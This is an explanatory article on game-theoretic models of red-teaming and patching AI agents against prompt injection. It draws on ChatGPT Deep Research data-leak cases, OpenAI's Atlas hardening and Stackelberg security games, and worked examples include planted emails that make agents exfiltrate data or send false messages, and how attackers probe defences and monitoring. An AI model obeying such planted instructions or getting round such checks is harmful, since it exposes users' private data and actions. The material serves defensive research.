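# Game-theoretic models of red-teaming and patching AI systems when the attacker's payoffs are unknown

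## Red teaming, patching and the parts of a game

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its operator's behalf to find flaws before hostile attackers do. Developers of AI systems use it on chatbots and on agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as reading mail, opening web pages and running code. When a red team finds a flaw, the developer patches it, releases the new version and starts again. Staff and time are limited, and attackers study the new version too, so the choice of what to test and patch depends on what attackers will do next. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, whose results depend on what others decide.

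Game-theoretic models of red teaming have two players, a defender who runs and protects the AI system and an attacker who tries to make it do what the defender forbids. Each player has payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much that player values each outcome. The defender can estimate its own payoffs from the damage a breach would do. It seldom knows the attacker's payoffs, and the hard part is choosing a defence without them.

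### A flaw, a patch and a second flaw

Deep Research, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, reads many sources, including the user's mailbox if the user allows it, and writes up what it finds. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware told OpenAI that a single crafted email could make this agent gather private data and send it out from OpenAI's own servers. The user did not have to open the email; the agent only had to come across it during an ordinary task. Radware (2025) dates its report to 18 June and OpenAI's notice of a fix to 3 September, 77 days later.

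The attack was a prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, redirect its behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* emphasises that these instructions come from a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a harmful request as fiction. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the product's developer, and calls the planted kind "indirect". Indirect injection is the main worry for an assistant with tools.

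A patch is any change that stops a known attack, whether retraining, a filter, a narrower permission or a code fix. The stolen data had left inside web addresses that the agent put together, so OpenAI's first patch narrowed a permission by barring ChatGPT from altering the addresses it opens. By the end of September, Zvika Babo, one of the Radware researchers, had reported an attack that got data out without the agent altering any address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates OpenAI's patch for that attack to 16 December.

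Two more terms help explain what went wrong in September. The attack surface is the set of all attacks that the deployed system allows. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, treat a prompt and its context (the earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tools and permissions) as one attack, because the same sentence can be harmless to a chatbot and dangerous to an agent that sends mail. New features therefore enlarge the attack surface even if nobody invents a new technique. An attack family is a set of attacks that a single patch can close. Families overlap because different patches may stop the same attack. OpenAI's first patch closed the family of leaks in which the agent rewrites an address, and Babo's second attack was just outside that family.

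OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a patch for a wider family of attacks. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations keeps an index of public web addresses, and the agent may load an address automatically only if it is in the index. OpenAI reasons that an address known independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the user sees a warning or the agent looks elsewhere. OpenAI decided against a plain list of trusted sites, partly because those sites can redirect visitors elsewhere and partly because constant false alarms teach people to click through them. The index check does not protect against misleading instructions on a page that the agent is allowed to read. Neither does Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting whose release Willison (2026) noted in June. It limits outgoing requests, which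 makes it harder for a successful injection to send data out, but the injection can still reach the agent and spoil its answer.

### Testing a patch against an attacker who adapts

Outsiders found both of those flaws, but the same cycle also runs inside the company. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser whose agent clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections, rewarding it for attacks that worked. The model found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI released a retrained agent with stronger safeguards around it. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Gavish (2026) takes the same view of Google's products in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

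The easiest way to test a patch is to replay the attack that prompted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack found into a regression test, a stored check that each later version must pass before release, because an agent that withstood its red team may fail after a model upgrade. The aim is retention, which means that later updates do not undo earlier patches. Storing the test does not guarantee retention because, as Majumdar and Chavan point out, a system can start failing a test that is still in the database.

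Replaying old attacks is also weak evidence about the rest of the family. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues therefore trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks that their automated attacker had found, and kept the stronger half for the test. They also kept one whole area of work, coding with tools, out of training, and checked whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. This is much better than replay, but a fixed set of test attacks still represents an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack works.) Once the attacker could adapt to the defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

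One way to build adaptation into the test is to patch each flaw quickly and search again. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes an automated system that makes a makeshift patch for each flaw it finds, such as blocking an instruction, restricting an interface or isolating a source, and then attacks the patched agent. These patches keep the search from finding the same flaw repeatedly.

Attackers outside the laboratory have adapted too. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early injections could be blunt commands in a web page, but the effective ones now resemble the social engineering used on people. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that looked like routine office correspondence and worked half the time in testing. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such messages, so OpenAI aims to limit what a deceived agent can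 do.

### The vocabulary of games

A small made-up example introduces the terms. Suppose the defender has time to red-team one channel this month, either email or web pages, and fixes every flaw in the channel it tests. The attacker also has time to work on one channel. A successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker through email and 2 through a web page. An attack on a tested channel fails and is worth 0.

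| Attacker's payoff | Attacker uses email | Attacker uses a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Defender tests email | 0 | 2 |
| Defender tests web pages | 4 | 0 |

The players are the defender and the attacker. A strategy is a player's full plan, such as "test email" or, in a longer game, "test email until somebody reports a web attack, then switch". A best response is the strategy that earns a player the highest payoff against the other player's strategy. If the defender always tests email, the attacker's best response is to use the web page, which earns a payoff of 2.

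A mixed strategy chooses at random, with fixed probabilities. If the defender each month tests email with probability 2/3 and web pages with probability 1/3, an attack through email earns on average 4 × 1/3 and an attack through a web page earns 2 × 2/3, both equal to 4/3. An attacker who knows the probabilities but not this month's draw can expect at most 4/3, compared with 2 if the defender always tests email.

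In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, a swindler who talks a support agent into a 50-dollar refund gains exactly what the shop loses. Many attacks on AI systems are not zero-sum. In a demonstration that OpenAI published for Atlas, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. That could do the user great harm and bring the attacker almost nothing. The defender can work out the attacker's payoffs from its own losses only if the game is zero-sum. Otherwise it needs another source of information about them.

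Play is simultaneous if neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, for example when the attacker writes an email in the same week that the defender draws up its test plan. It is sequential if one side moves after seeing what the other did, as Babo did when he bypassed OpenAI's September patch. Most security models are sequential, with the defender moving first by choosing a strategy it cannot take back, called a commitment.

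### What a model has to settle

Anyone modeling the ChatGPT case as a game must start by deciding who moves first. OpenAI releases a version and outsiders then probe it, which makes the defender the leader. But the September patch was a response to an attack, so a model that stops after one round leaves out such responses.

The attacker and defender also have different information. Outsiders can send inputs to ChatGPT and watch what it does, but they can't see the rule behind a patch or the agent's hidden reasoning. The defender can see all of its own system but learns of an attack only if its monitoring catches it or someone reports it.

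The model also needs a way to represent the possible attacks. The table above lists two. OpenAI describes the places where a browser agent may encounter hostile instructions as effectively unbounded, including calendar invites, shared documents and any page on the web. A realistic model therefore has to group attacks into families or work without a full list.

A model must also define what a patch does. A patch may close one attack or a whole family of attacks, either with certainty or with some probability, and a later update may undo it. It may also cause false alarms and refused requests. The September patch would look perfect in a model that assumes every patch closes a whole family but defines that family too narrowly.

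That leaves what the attacker wants, and here the defender has the least to go on.

### Why the attacker's payoffs stay out of sight

Attackers want very different things. Google's security researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns of prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that they found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents off a site, search-ranking tricks, helpful guidance, and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reprints an extract in which Google judged that most of the writers were individuals running experiments or playing pranks. A few sites carried commands meant to delete every file on a visitor's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. It is hard to quantify what such a writer gains. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025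 and February 2026, but that percentage doesn't show how many attacks there were.

Wording is also a poor guide to intent. Google found that the vast majority of its early matches were false alarms, many of them research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

OpenAI sees different attackers in its own product. It wrote in March 2026 that the attacks it meets most often try to take a secret from a conversation and pass it to a third party. This is compatible with Google's account, because Google searched public pages for known patterns, and a search like that would miss Radware's attack, which travelled by private email. Still, a defender who estimated the attacker's payoffs from Google's sample would prepare for vandals rather than the thieves in OpenAI's. The payoffs of state attackers would be even harder to estimate. An intelligence service might want a single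 official's mailbox, spend almost any amount to get it and take great care to leave no trace, so the defender would have very little data on its best-funded attacker.

Successful attacks are also the most likely to go unseen. Radware stressed that its victim would have noticed nothing, and that a business customer would have found no evidence on its own network, because the data left from OpenAI's side. OpenAI explains that a leak can happen while the agent loads an image in the background. It reports that most of the data-stealing attacks it knows of fail, but attacks that the safeguards stop are more likely to leave a record than attacks that get past them. Incident reports reveal some of the missed attacks, but only after somebody has been harmed.

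Even a complete log of attempts would record only the attacker's choices, and a choice gives at most a ranking. An attacker who targets email rather than web pages may value them at 4 and 2, or at 4 and 3.9. The attacker may even value web pages more but find them harder to exploit. The choice depends on preferences, costs and skill, and the log does not separate them.

### What a red team works for

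A red team's targets may differ from what real attackers want, because the defender sets the red team's payoffs. Wallace and colleagues gave their automated attacker its goals, such as stealing simulated private data or running untrusted code, and rewarded it only for reaching them within fixed limits. It could change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. These limits are sensible, since an attack that no outsider could mount would be of little use. But a real attacker chooses the goal and may drop it for an easier one. *ASPIRE* (2026) makes a similar criticism of automated red teaming in general, that most methods work towards goals, entry points and tests of success fixed in advance.

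Red teams and attackers also differ in what they can see. The automated attacker for Atlas reads the target's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, and tries attacks against a simulation before committing to one. OpenAI rightly counts this as an advantage in finding flaws first, but it also makes the internal attacker's effort a doubtful guide to how much effort an outsider would need to exploit the same flaw. Outsiders may need more effort without these advantages, but they may also need less, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find whole classes of attack that their system never considered.

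An attacker needs only one attack that works, but a red team should look for many different ones, because each family of attacks needs its own patch. *AutoPI* therefore treats the number of distinct working techniques as a goal separate from the success rate. A red team paid only for its success rate could do well by repeatedly rewording one good attack.

Outside researchers have a third kind of payoff. Babo sent his second attack to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws. Radware sells security products and advertised a webinar along with its first discovery. Fortune (2025) noted that Brave, which makes a browser, had disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's rival browser, Comet. All of them gain from publishing a flaw, and Radware did so after OpenAI had fixed it. A thief, however, gains from keeping a flaw secret. Majumdar and Chavan write the attacker's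 payoff as a benefit for every unit of time that the exploit stays usable, minus the cost of the search, so an attacker with that payoff would want to avoid publication.

Public contests produce the largest records of people attacking AI agents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, with rates for single models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. These figures are good evidence of how often a motivated person succeeds, but much weaker evidence of what an attacker would choose to target, because the organisers wrote the 41 scenarios.

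## The leader-follower security game

The Stackelberg security game is the standard model of a defender who moves first. Researchers developed it for places such as airports, where the police have too few officers to guard every entrance and an attacker can watch them for weeks before acting. The defender (the leader) commits to a randomised plan of protection. The attacker (the follower) studies the plan and then picks a target.

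### Targets, coverage and payoffs

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a compact version of the game. The defender has m identical resources, such as guards, to protect n targets, where n is larger than m. An attack succeeds if the target has no guard that day and fails if it has one. Each day the defender draws an assignment of guards at random, and the coverage cᵢ is the probability that target i gets a guard. Each coverage is at most 1, and the coverages sum to at most m. Any coverages within those limits can be produced by some probability distribution over assignments, so the defender can choose the coverages directly. With three guards and 100 targets, the defender chooses 100 coverages instead of a probability for each of 161,700 assignments.

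Four payoffs describe each target. The defender gets rᵢ from a blocked attack on target i and pᵢ from an unblocked one. The attacker gets Pᵢ from a blocked attack and Rᵢ from an unblocked one. The expected payoffs from an attack on target i are then:

Defender: cᵢrᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)pᵢ

Attacker: (1 − cᵢ)Rᵢ + cᵢPᵢ

The model requires rᵢ > pᵢ and Rᵢ > Pᵢ, so more coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The game need not be zero-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) points out that an attacker may care about propaganda or the cost of mounting an attack, both of which may matter little to the defender.

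The attacker sees the probability that each target is covered, but not which targets are covered that day, and then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. The model also requires the defender to stick to its commitment, as *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) emphasises.

### An example with two attack families

Suppose an AI agent handles a user's mail and files, and the defender can run only one thorough check per session. It can check for spam attacks, which hijack the agent to send advertisements, or for deletion attacks, which make the agent destroy files. If a spam attack is not blocked, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If a deletion attack is not blocked, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 4. If an attack is blocked, both sides get 0. The attacker's payoffs match those in an example by Gan and colleagues, but their defender loses 1 from either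 attack. The unequal losses here make a wrong prediction about the attacker more harmful to the defender.

Suppose the defender checks a session for spam attacks with probability c and for deletion attacks with probability 1 − c. The attacker's expected payoff is then 3(1 − c) from a spam attack and c from a deletion attack.

| c | Attacker's payoff from spam | Attacker's payoff from deletion | Best response | Defender's loss | Worst loss, whatever the attacker does |
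|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | spam | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | spam | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | spam | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | spam | 0.26 | 2.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | either | 0.25 or 3 | 3 |
| 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | deletion | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | deletion | 4 | 4 |

As c rises from 0 to 3/4, the attacker keeps using spam and the defender loses less. At c = 3/4 the attacker is indifferent between spam and deletion, and above 3/4 it switches to deletion, which is far worse for the defender. The defender therefore wants c as high as possible without driving the attacker to deletion.

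A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a set of coverages and a target that together give the defender the highest payoff among all such pairs in which the target is a best response to the coverages. If the attacker has several best responses, the attacker is assumed to choose the one that is best for the defender. Here the equilibrium is c = 3/4 with a spam attack, and the defender loses 0.25. Without the rule about ties, the defender would have no best commitment. Coverage of 0.749 is better than 0.74, and 0.7499 is better still, but at exactly 0.75 the attacker might choose deletion.

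The usual way to compute the equilibrium uses one linear program for each of the attacker's targets. (A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, which computers do quickly.) Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, credit the method to Conitzer and Sandholm (2006). The program for target t finds the coverages that maximise cₜrₜ + (1 − cₜ)pₜ, the defender's payoff from an attack on t, subject to three constraints:

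- attacking t pays the attacker at least as much as attacking any other target;
- each coverage lies between 0 and 1;
- the coverages add up to at most m.

The defender solves all n programs and keeps the solution with the smallest loss. In the example, the program for spam minimises 1 − c subject to 3(1 − c) ≥ c, which gives c = 3/4 and a loss of 0.25. The program for deletion minimises 4c subject to c ≥ 3(1 − c), which also gives c = 3/4 but with a loss of 3, so the defender keeps the first solution. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* proves that the separate programs can be merged into one.

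### When the tie breaks the other way

Both programs stopped at the same value of c, where the attacker is indifferent between spam and deletion. The defender loses 0.25 if the attacker chooses spam and 3 if it chooses deletion. The standard fix is to lower c slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers spam. Lowering c to 0.74 raises the loss from spam to 0.26, which adds only 0.01 to the loss. But the attacker then prefers spam by just 0.04, so it will try deletion instead if it overestimates deletion's payoff relative to spam's by more than that.

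Ties at the optimum are common because the computation adjusts each coverage level until it reaches a constraint. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studied the placement of decoys in two computer networks with real vulnerabilities. At the computed equilibrium, five targets were tied in one game and nine in the other. The defender's equilibrium payoff was higher than its payoff against an attacker who picks among the tied targets at random, by about half a point in the first game and about 17 points in the second. In the spam and deletion example, the defender loses (0.25 + 3)/2 = 1.625 on average if the attacker chooses randomly at the tie.

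*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) notes that a leader who wrongly counts on favourable ties can lose an arbitrarily large amount. If the defender lost 400 instead of 4 from a deletion attack, the predicted equilibrium loss would still be 0.25, but an unfavourable tie would lead to a loss of 300.

A defender who doesn't want to rely on predicting the attacker can use the maximin strategy, the commitment that minimizes its worst possible loss. This strategy makes the two possible losses equal, so 1 − c = 4c and c = 0.2, and the defender loses 0.8 whichever attack comes. The defender needs to know only its own losses of 1 and 4 to calculate this. The switching point of 3/4 depends only on the attacker's payoffs of 3 and 1, and knowing them lets the defender cut its loss from 0.8 to about 0.25, provided the attacker behaves as predicted.

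### What the defender gains by moving first

If the attacker can't see c, the game is simultaneous, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In the example, the defender again checks for spam with probability 3/4, and the attacker tries spam with probability 4/5 and deletion with probability 1/5. The defender's average loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8, more than three times its loss when the attacker can see c.

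The defender uses the same strategy in both games but loses less when it commits first. If the attacker always tried spam in the simultaneous game, the defender would check only for spam, and the attacker would then do better with deletion. In equilibrium, the attacker must use deletion often enough that the defender gains nothing by changing its strategy. When the defender commits, it stays at 3/4, or just below it, even though it knows that spam is coming. An attacker who can see this gains nothing by switching to deletion.

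More generally, the main result of *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) is that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which a trusted mediator privately suggests a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring it. For Nash equilibria, the reason is that the leader can commit to its Nash strategy, and the follower will then choose a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favor. The leader therefore does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, and committing to a different strategy may give it a higher payoff.

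Korzhyk and colleagues asked what a defender should do if it doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. They proved that a defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. In the example, that payoff is the larger of 3(1 − c) and c, which is lowest at c = 3/4. They also proved that every strong Stackelberg strategy is a Nash strategy if any resource that can cover a group of targets together can also cover any part of that group. Single checks for spam or deletion meet this condition, so the defender can use c = 3/4 whether or not the attacker is watching, although its loss still depends on which is true.

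Their counterexample shows that the Stackelberg and Nash strategies can differ greatly without the condition. One resource can cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. In the simultaneous game, the defender always covers 1 and 2, the attacker attacks target 2, and the defender gets −2. As leader, the defender covers 1 and 2 half the time and 3 and 4 the other half. This keeps target 1 attractive to the attacker, and the defender gets 9.5. In most of the games that Korzhyk and colleagues generated without the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was still a Nash strategy. It often wasn't when the attacker could attack several targets at once.

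The two games also differ in what the attacker must know. An attacker that sees the coverages doesn't need to know anything about the defender's payoffs, while in the simultaneous game it has to work out what the defender wants. Korzhyk and colleagues find it much harder to justify in practice the assumption that the attacker can do this. The defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs in both games.

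### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. By November it was also assigning dog patrols to terminals. According to Pita and colleagues, the police had previously alternated their checkpoints, which risked making the schedule predictable.

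The targets in ARMOR's checkpoint game are the inbound roads. The payoffs reflect the damage an attack via each road could do, the attacker's capability and the chance that a busy checkpoint misses a car. The game is not zero-sum, partly because an attacker might value the publicity even if caught. The police also faced different kinds of people, such as smugglers and terrorists, so ARMOR represents several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and an assumed probability. Having several types makes this a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

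The game is much harder to compute when there are several attacker types. The dog-patrol game had 784 possible assignments for the police, eight terminals to attack and at least four attacker types. Four types with eight options each give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations of responses, and the method that solves one program per response has to consider them all. In tests, that method could handle only two types within 20 minutes, while ARMOR's algorithm solved the game with four types in under 80 seconds.

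Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with a uniform lottery that ignores the value of targets. For one checkpoint and an assumed 10% to 90% split between two attacker types, ARMOR's expected payoff was −1.72 and the uniform lottery's was −2.112. On a typical Friday, three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams placed uniformly scored −1.47. These comparisons assumed the same payoffs and best-responding attacker that ARMOR had used to optimise its schedules, so ARMOR could not have scored lower with equal resources, though its higher score with half as many dog teams was not guaranteed. The comparisons measure how much weighting targets by value matters if the payoffs are right. Pita and colleagues claim optimality only on the assumption that the rewards are accurate.

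Another test varied the assumed shares of the two attacker types, and the schedule stayed the same for shares between 10% and 90%. This is reassuring about the shares but not about each type's payoffs, which the test held fixed.

The evidence from the field is weaker. Officers liked the system and spent less time on scheduling, and they made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car. But there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many arrests the old schedule would have produced, and arrest counts don't measure how many attackers stayed away. *Security Applications* (2009), a short review of such systems, warns that controlled experiments are often impossible in a deployed setting and that laboratory experiments leave out features of the real problem. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld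 and colleagues, 2010) adds that running times and proofs of optimality, the usual evidence in computer science, may be largely irrelevant to evaluating deployed systems. ARMOR showed that a police force could solve a realistic security game and follow the solution daily, but it could not show that the game described the attackers correctly.

Commitment also had a practical limit at the airport, because officers sometimes had intelligence that ARMOR lacked. The program therefore let them force or forbid a checkpoint, but frequent overrides could completely change the probabilities. It warned users when they overrode a choice that it rated very likely or very unlikely.

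### Can attackers observe an AI system's defences?

Outsiders can probe a chatbot more easily than they can watch an airport checkpoint, but they learn about its defences from samples and do not see the underlying probabilities.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) models a follower who sees a limited number of draws from the leader's strategy and best-responds to their frequencies. If the defender chose c = 0.74 and the attacker can tell which check ran in each of 20 sessions, there is about a 38% chance that the attacker will see 16 or more checks for spam, conclude that c is above 3/4 and switch to deletion. The defender's average loss is then about 1.27, even if exact ties go its way, which is worse than the maximin strategy's 0.8. Against the same attacker, a defender at c = 0.5 would lose only about 0.51, because the attacker would almost never see 16 or more checks for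 spam. The attacker would need to watch about 10,000 sessions to reduce its chance of wrongly choosing deletion at c = 0.74 to about 1%. Defenders facing attackers who probe only a little should therefore stay well away from the switching point.

Prompt injection gives the attacker an even weaker signal. An attacker who plants an email and receives no data cannot tell whether a check caught the email, the agent ignored it, or the user never asked about their mail. The attacker can test the email on their own account, but this helps only if the defence treats that account and the target's alike.

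Secrecy hurts the defender in this model, because the defender's advantage depends on the attacker seeing the commitment. In the example, hiding c raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.8. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) covers attackers who can tell some of the defender's actions apart but not others, as an outsider might notice a refusal but not a silent log entry. The paper reports cases in which slightly less visibility greatly hurt the defender, but in its simulations a little visibility gave the defender most of the benefit of full visibility. This suggests that a developer could publish how often it checks for each family without publishing how the checks work.

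The standard model also assumes that the leader sticks to its chosen defence. A developer that revises its defence after every report, as OpenAI did twice in 2025, does not meet this assumption. The assumption is more reasonable for the period between two releases.

### Is the defence random?

Most of the patches described so far are deterministic. OpenAI's index check applies to every address the agent tries to load automatically, and a permission the developer has removed stays removed in every session. In the game's terms, these defences set coverage to 1 for some families and 0 for others.

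Language models add another kind of randomness. The same injection may work in one session and fail in the next; one from 2025 worked half the time in testing. But the defender did not choose that probability and can't easily shift it from one attack family to another.

A developer could randomise by drawing a check afresh for each session. It could also draw once per release, for instance by choosing at random which family to patch each month, but attackers could then probe the released version until they knew which family it blocks. If the developer patched spam, attackers would use deletion and the developer would lose 4. If it patched deletion, they would use spam and it would lose 1. When the developer patches spam with probability c, its expected loss is 4c + (1 − c), which is lowest at c = 0, where it equals 1. Randomising therefore does not help once attackers can see the result of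 the draw, and the developer should patch deletion, the more damaging family.

Even a fresh draw for each session protects poorly against repeated attempts. At c = 3/4, an attacker who tries spam in ten sessions has a 94% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker caught at an airport checkpoint goes to jail, but a blocked attacker in the AI example gets 0 and tries again. The model can include a penalty for a blocked attack by making Pᵢ negative, but the developer has to actually impose it, perhaps by closing the account. That penalty is small if the attacker can open another account, and there may be none for someone who only planted a web page.

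### Can the defender divide its effort?

In the model, the defender can move a small amount of coverage from any target to any other. Live monitoring is nearly this flexible, since a developer can run an expensive monitor on 20% of sessions or send 2% of them to a human reviewer. The monitor need not be perfect, because the payoff for a covered target can account for missed attacks, as ARMOR's payoffs did.

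Engineering time is harder to divide than guards' time, because a half-finished patch usually fixes nothing. A finished patch protects every session at once and keeps working the next month, whereas a guard has to return to the checkpoint every day. The standard game has a single budget and a single attack, so it leaves out the lasting value of repairs.

Retraining a model on injections may also change its response to many families at once, and the developer may be unable to keep one improvement and drop another. This can break the condition of Korzhyk and colleagues, as it does for US air marshals, who have to fly complete round trips and so cannot cover the outward flight alone. If retraining against spam weakens the agent against deletion, adding protection to one target removes it from another, which the coverage formula does not allow for.

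### Does the defender know the targets?

Los Angeles police could count their roads and terminals, but a developer can list only the attack families that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's experience in 2025 showed how easily a new attack can fall just outside a listed family.

A family missing from the list gets no coverage, and it can also reverse the ranking of strategies. Suppose a third family, data theft, is unknown to the defender and gives the attacker a payoff of 2 and the defender a loss of 5. At c = 3/4, the listed attacks yield only 0.75, so the attacker steals data and the defender loses 5. At the maximin strategy of c = 0.2, spam still yields 2.4, so the attacker stays with spam and the defender loses 0.8. The supposedly optimal strategy does worse because it leaves the attacker with the least to gain from the listed families. The maximin strategy does better here only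 by luck, since an attacker who valued data theft at 2.5 would choose it under either strategy.

The security game fits AI systems best in a narrower task, deciding which live sessions receive an expensive check. The developer can list the attack families that the check detects, decide at random for each session whether to run it, publish the frequencies and close the accounts of the attackers it catches. It still has to estimate the point at which an attacker would switch to a different choice. That point depends on payoffs the developer cannot see, and small errors in estimating it matter. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) warns that in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, even a slight change in the follower's payoffs can sharply reduce the leader's.

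## Choosing a defence when the attacker's payoffs are uncertain

In the spam and deletion example, a defender who believes that the attacker values spam at 3 and deletion at 1 might check for spam with probability c = 0.74, a little below the switching point, and expect to lose 0.26. If the attacker actually values deletion at 1.1, spam is worth 3 × 0.26 = 0.78 to the attacker and deletion is worth 1.1 × 0.74 = 0.814. The attacker therefore deletes files, and the 10% error in one payoff raises the defender's loss to 2.96, about eleven times what the defender expected.

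The loss jumps because the attacker's payoffs affect the defender only through the attacker's choice of target. As the value of deletion rises from 1, the defender's loss stays at 0.26 until that value passes 0.78/0.74, or about 1.054, and then jumps to 2.96. A defender who knew that deletion was worth 1.1 to the attacker would lower c to about 0.73 and lose about 0.27. Overestimating the value of deletion does less harm. If deletion is worth only 0.9, the attacker still chooses spam, and the defender loses 0.26 when it could have lost 0.23.

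A defender who is unsure of the attacker's payoffs should therefore lower c. How much to lower it depends on what the defender is willing to assume about the attacker.

### A prior over attacker types

A prior gives each possible attacker type a probability before the defender sees any attack. One type, the spammer, is the attacker with payoffs 3 and 1. A second type, the vandal, values spam at 1 and deletion at 3. The vandal prefers spam only while 1 − c is at least 3c, so it switches to deletion at c = 1/4.

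Let p be the probability that the attacker is a spammer. At c = 1/4, both types use spam (if ties are broken in the defender's favour) and the defender loses 0.75. At c = 3/4, the defender loses 0.25 to a spammer and 3 to a vandal, so its expected loss is 0.25p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2.75p. This is below 0.75 only if p exceeds 9/11, or about 82%. Between the two switching points the expected loss is linear in c, so no value there beats both 1/4 and 3/4. A rough estimate of p is therefore enough, as long as the defender knows whether p is above or below 82%.

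Larger games are much harder to solve because, as with ARMOR's dog patrols, every added type multiplies the combinations of responses. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid listing the combinations with DOBSS, the algorithm inside ARMOR. It uses one yes-or-no variable q for each pair of a type and an attack, so four types and eight terminals need 32 such variables instead of 4,096 combinations. For every pair, it requires that

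0 ≤ (the type's best available payoff) − (its payoff from this attack) ≤ M(1 − q),

where M is a very large number. If q = 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the attack has to be a best response for that type. If q = 0, the condition allows any attack. Paruchuri and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as checking every combination, since the types do not affect one another. The problem remains NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

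The discontinuity remains under a prior over two types, because the prior treats each type's payoffs as exact. A defender who is 95% sure of facing a spammer will still choose c near 3/4, and will still lose about 3 to a spammer who values deletion at 1.1. The defender could add a type for every nearby pair of payoffs, but then the computation grows again.

### Intervals and the worst case

In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013), the defender specifies only a lowest and a highest value for each of the attacker's payoffs, without assigning probabilities to the values in that range. For any given coverages, each target then has a lowest and a highest expected payoff for the attacker. The attacker can guarantee an expected payoff of at least R, the largest of the lowest expected payoffs, so any target whose highest expected payoff reaches R could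 be the attacker's best response. The defender chooses the coverages that minimise its largest loss over all such targets.

Suppose the defender trusts its estimates of 3 for spam and 1 for deletion to within 10%, so that spam is worth between 2.7 and 3.3 to the attacker and deletion between 0.9 and 1.1. Deletion cannot be a best response as long as 1.1c is less than 2.7(1 − c), which holds for c below about 0.711. The defender can choose c = 0.71 and lose at most 0.29. This is 0.04 more than the equilibrium loss of 0.25, but it protects the defender against an error that lost it 2.96.

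Wider intervals increase the defender's loss. If the defender knows only that each attack is worth between 1 and 3 to the attacker, it has to keep c below 1/4 and loses about 0.75. If deletion could be worth more than four times as much as spam, the intervals don't help, and the defender's best choice is the maximin strategy, which loses 0.8. Four is also the ratio of the defender's own losses from the two attacks.

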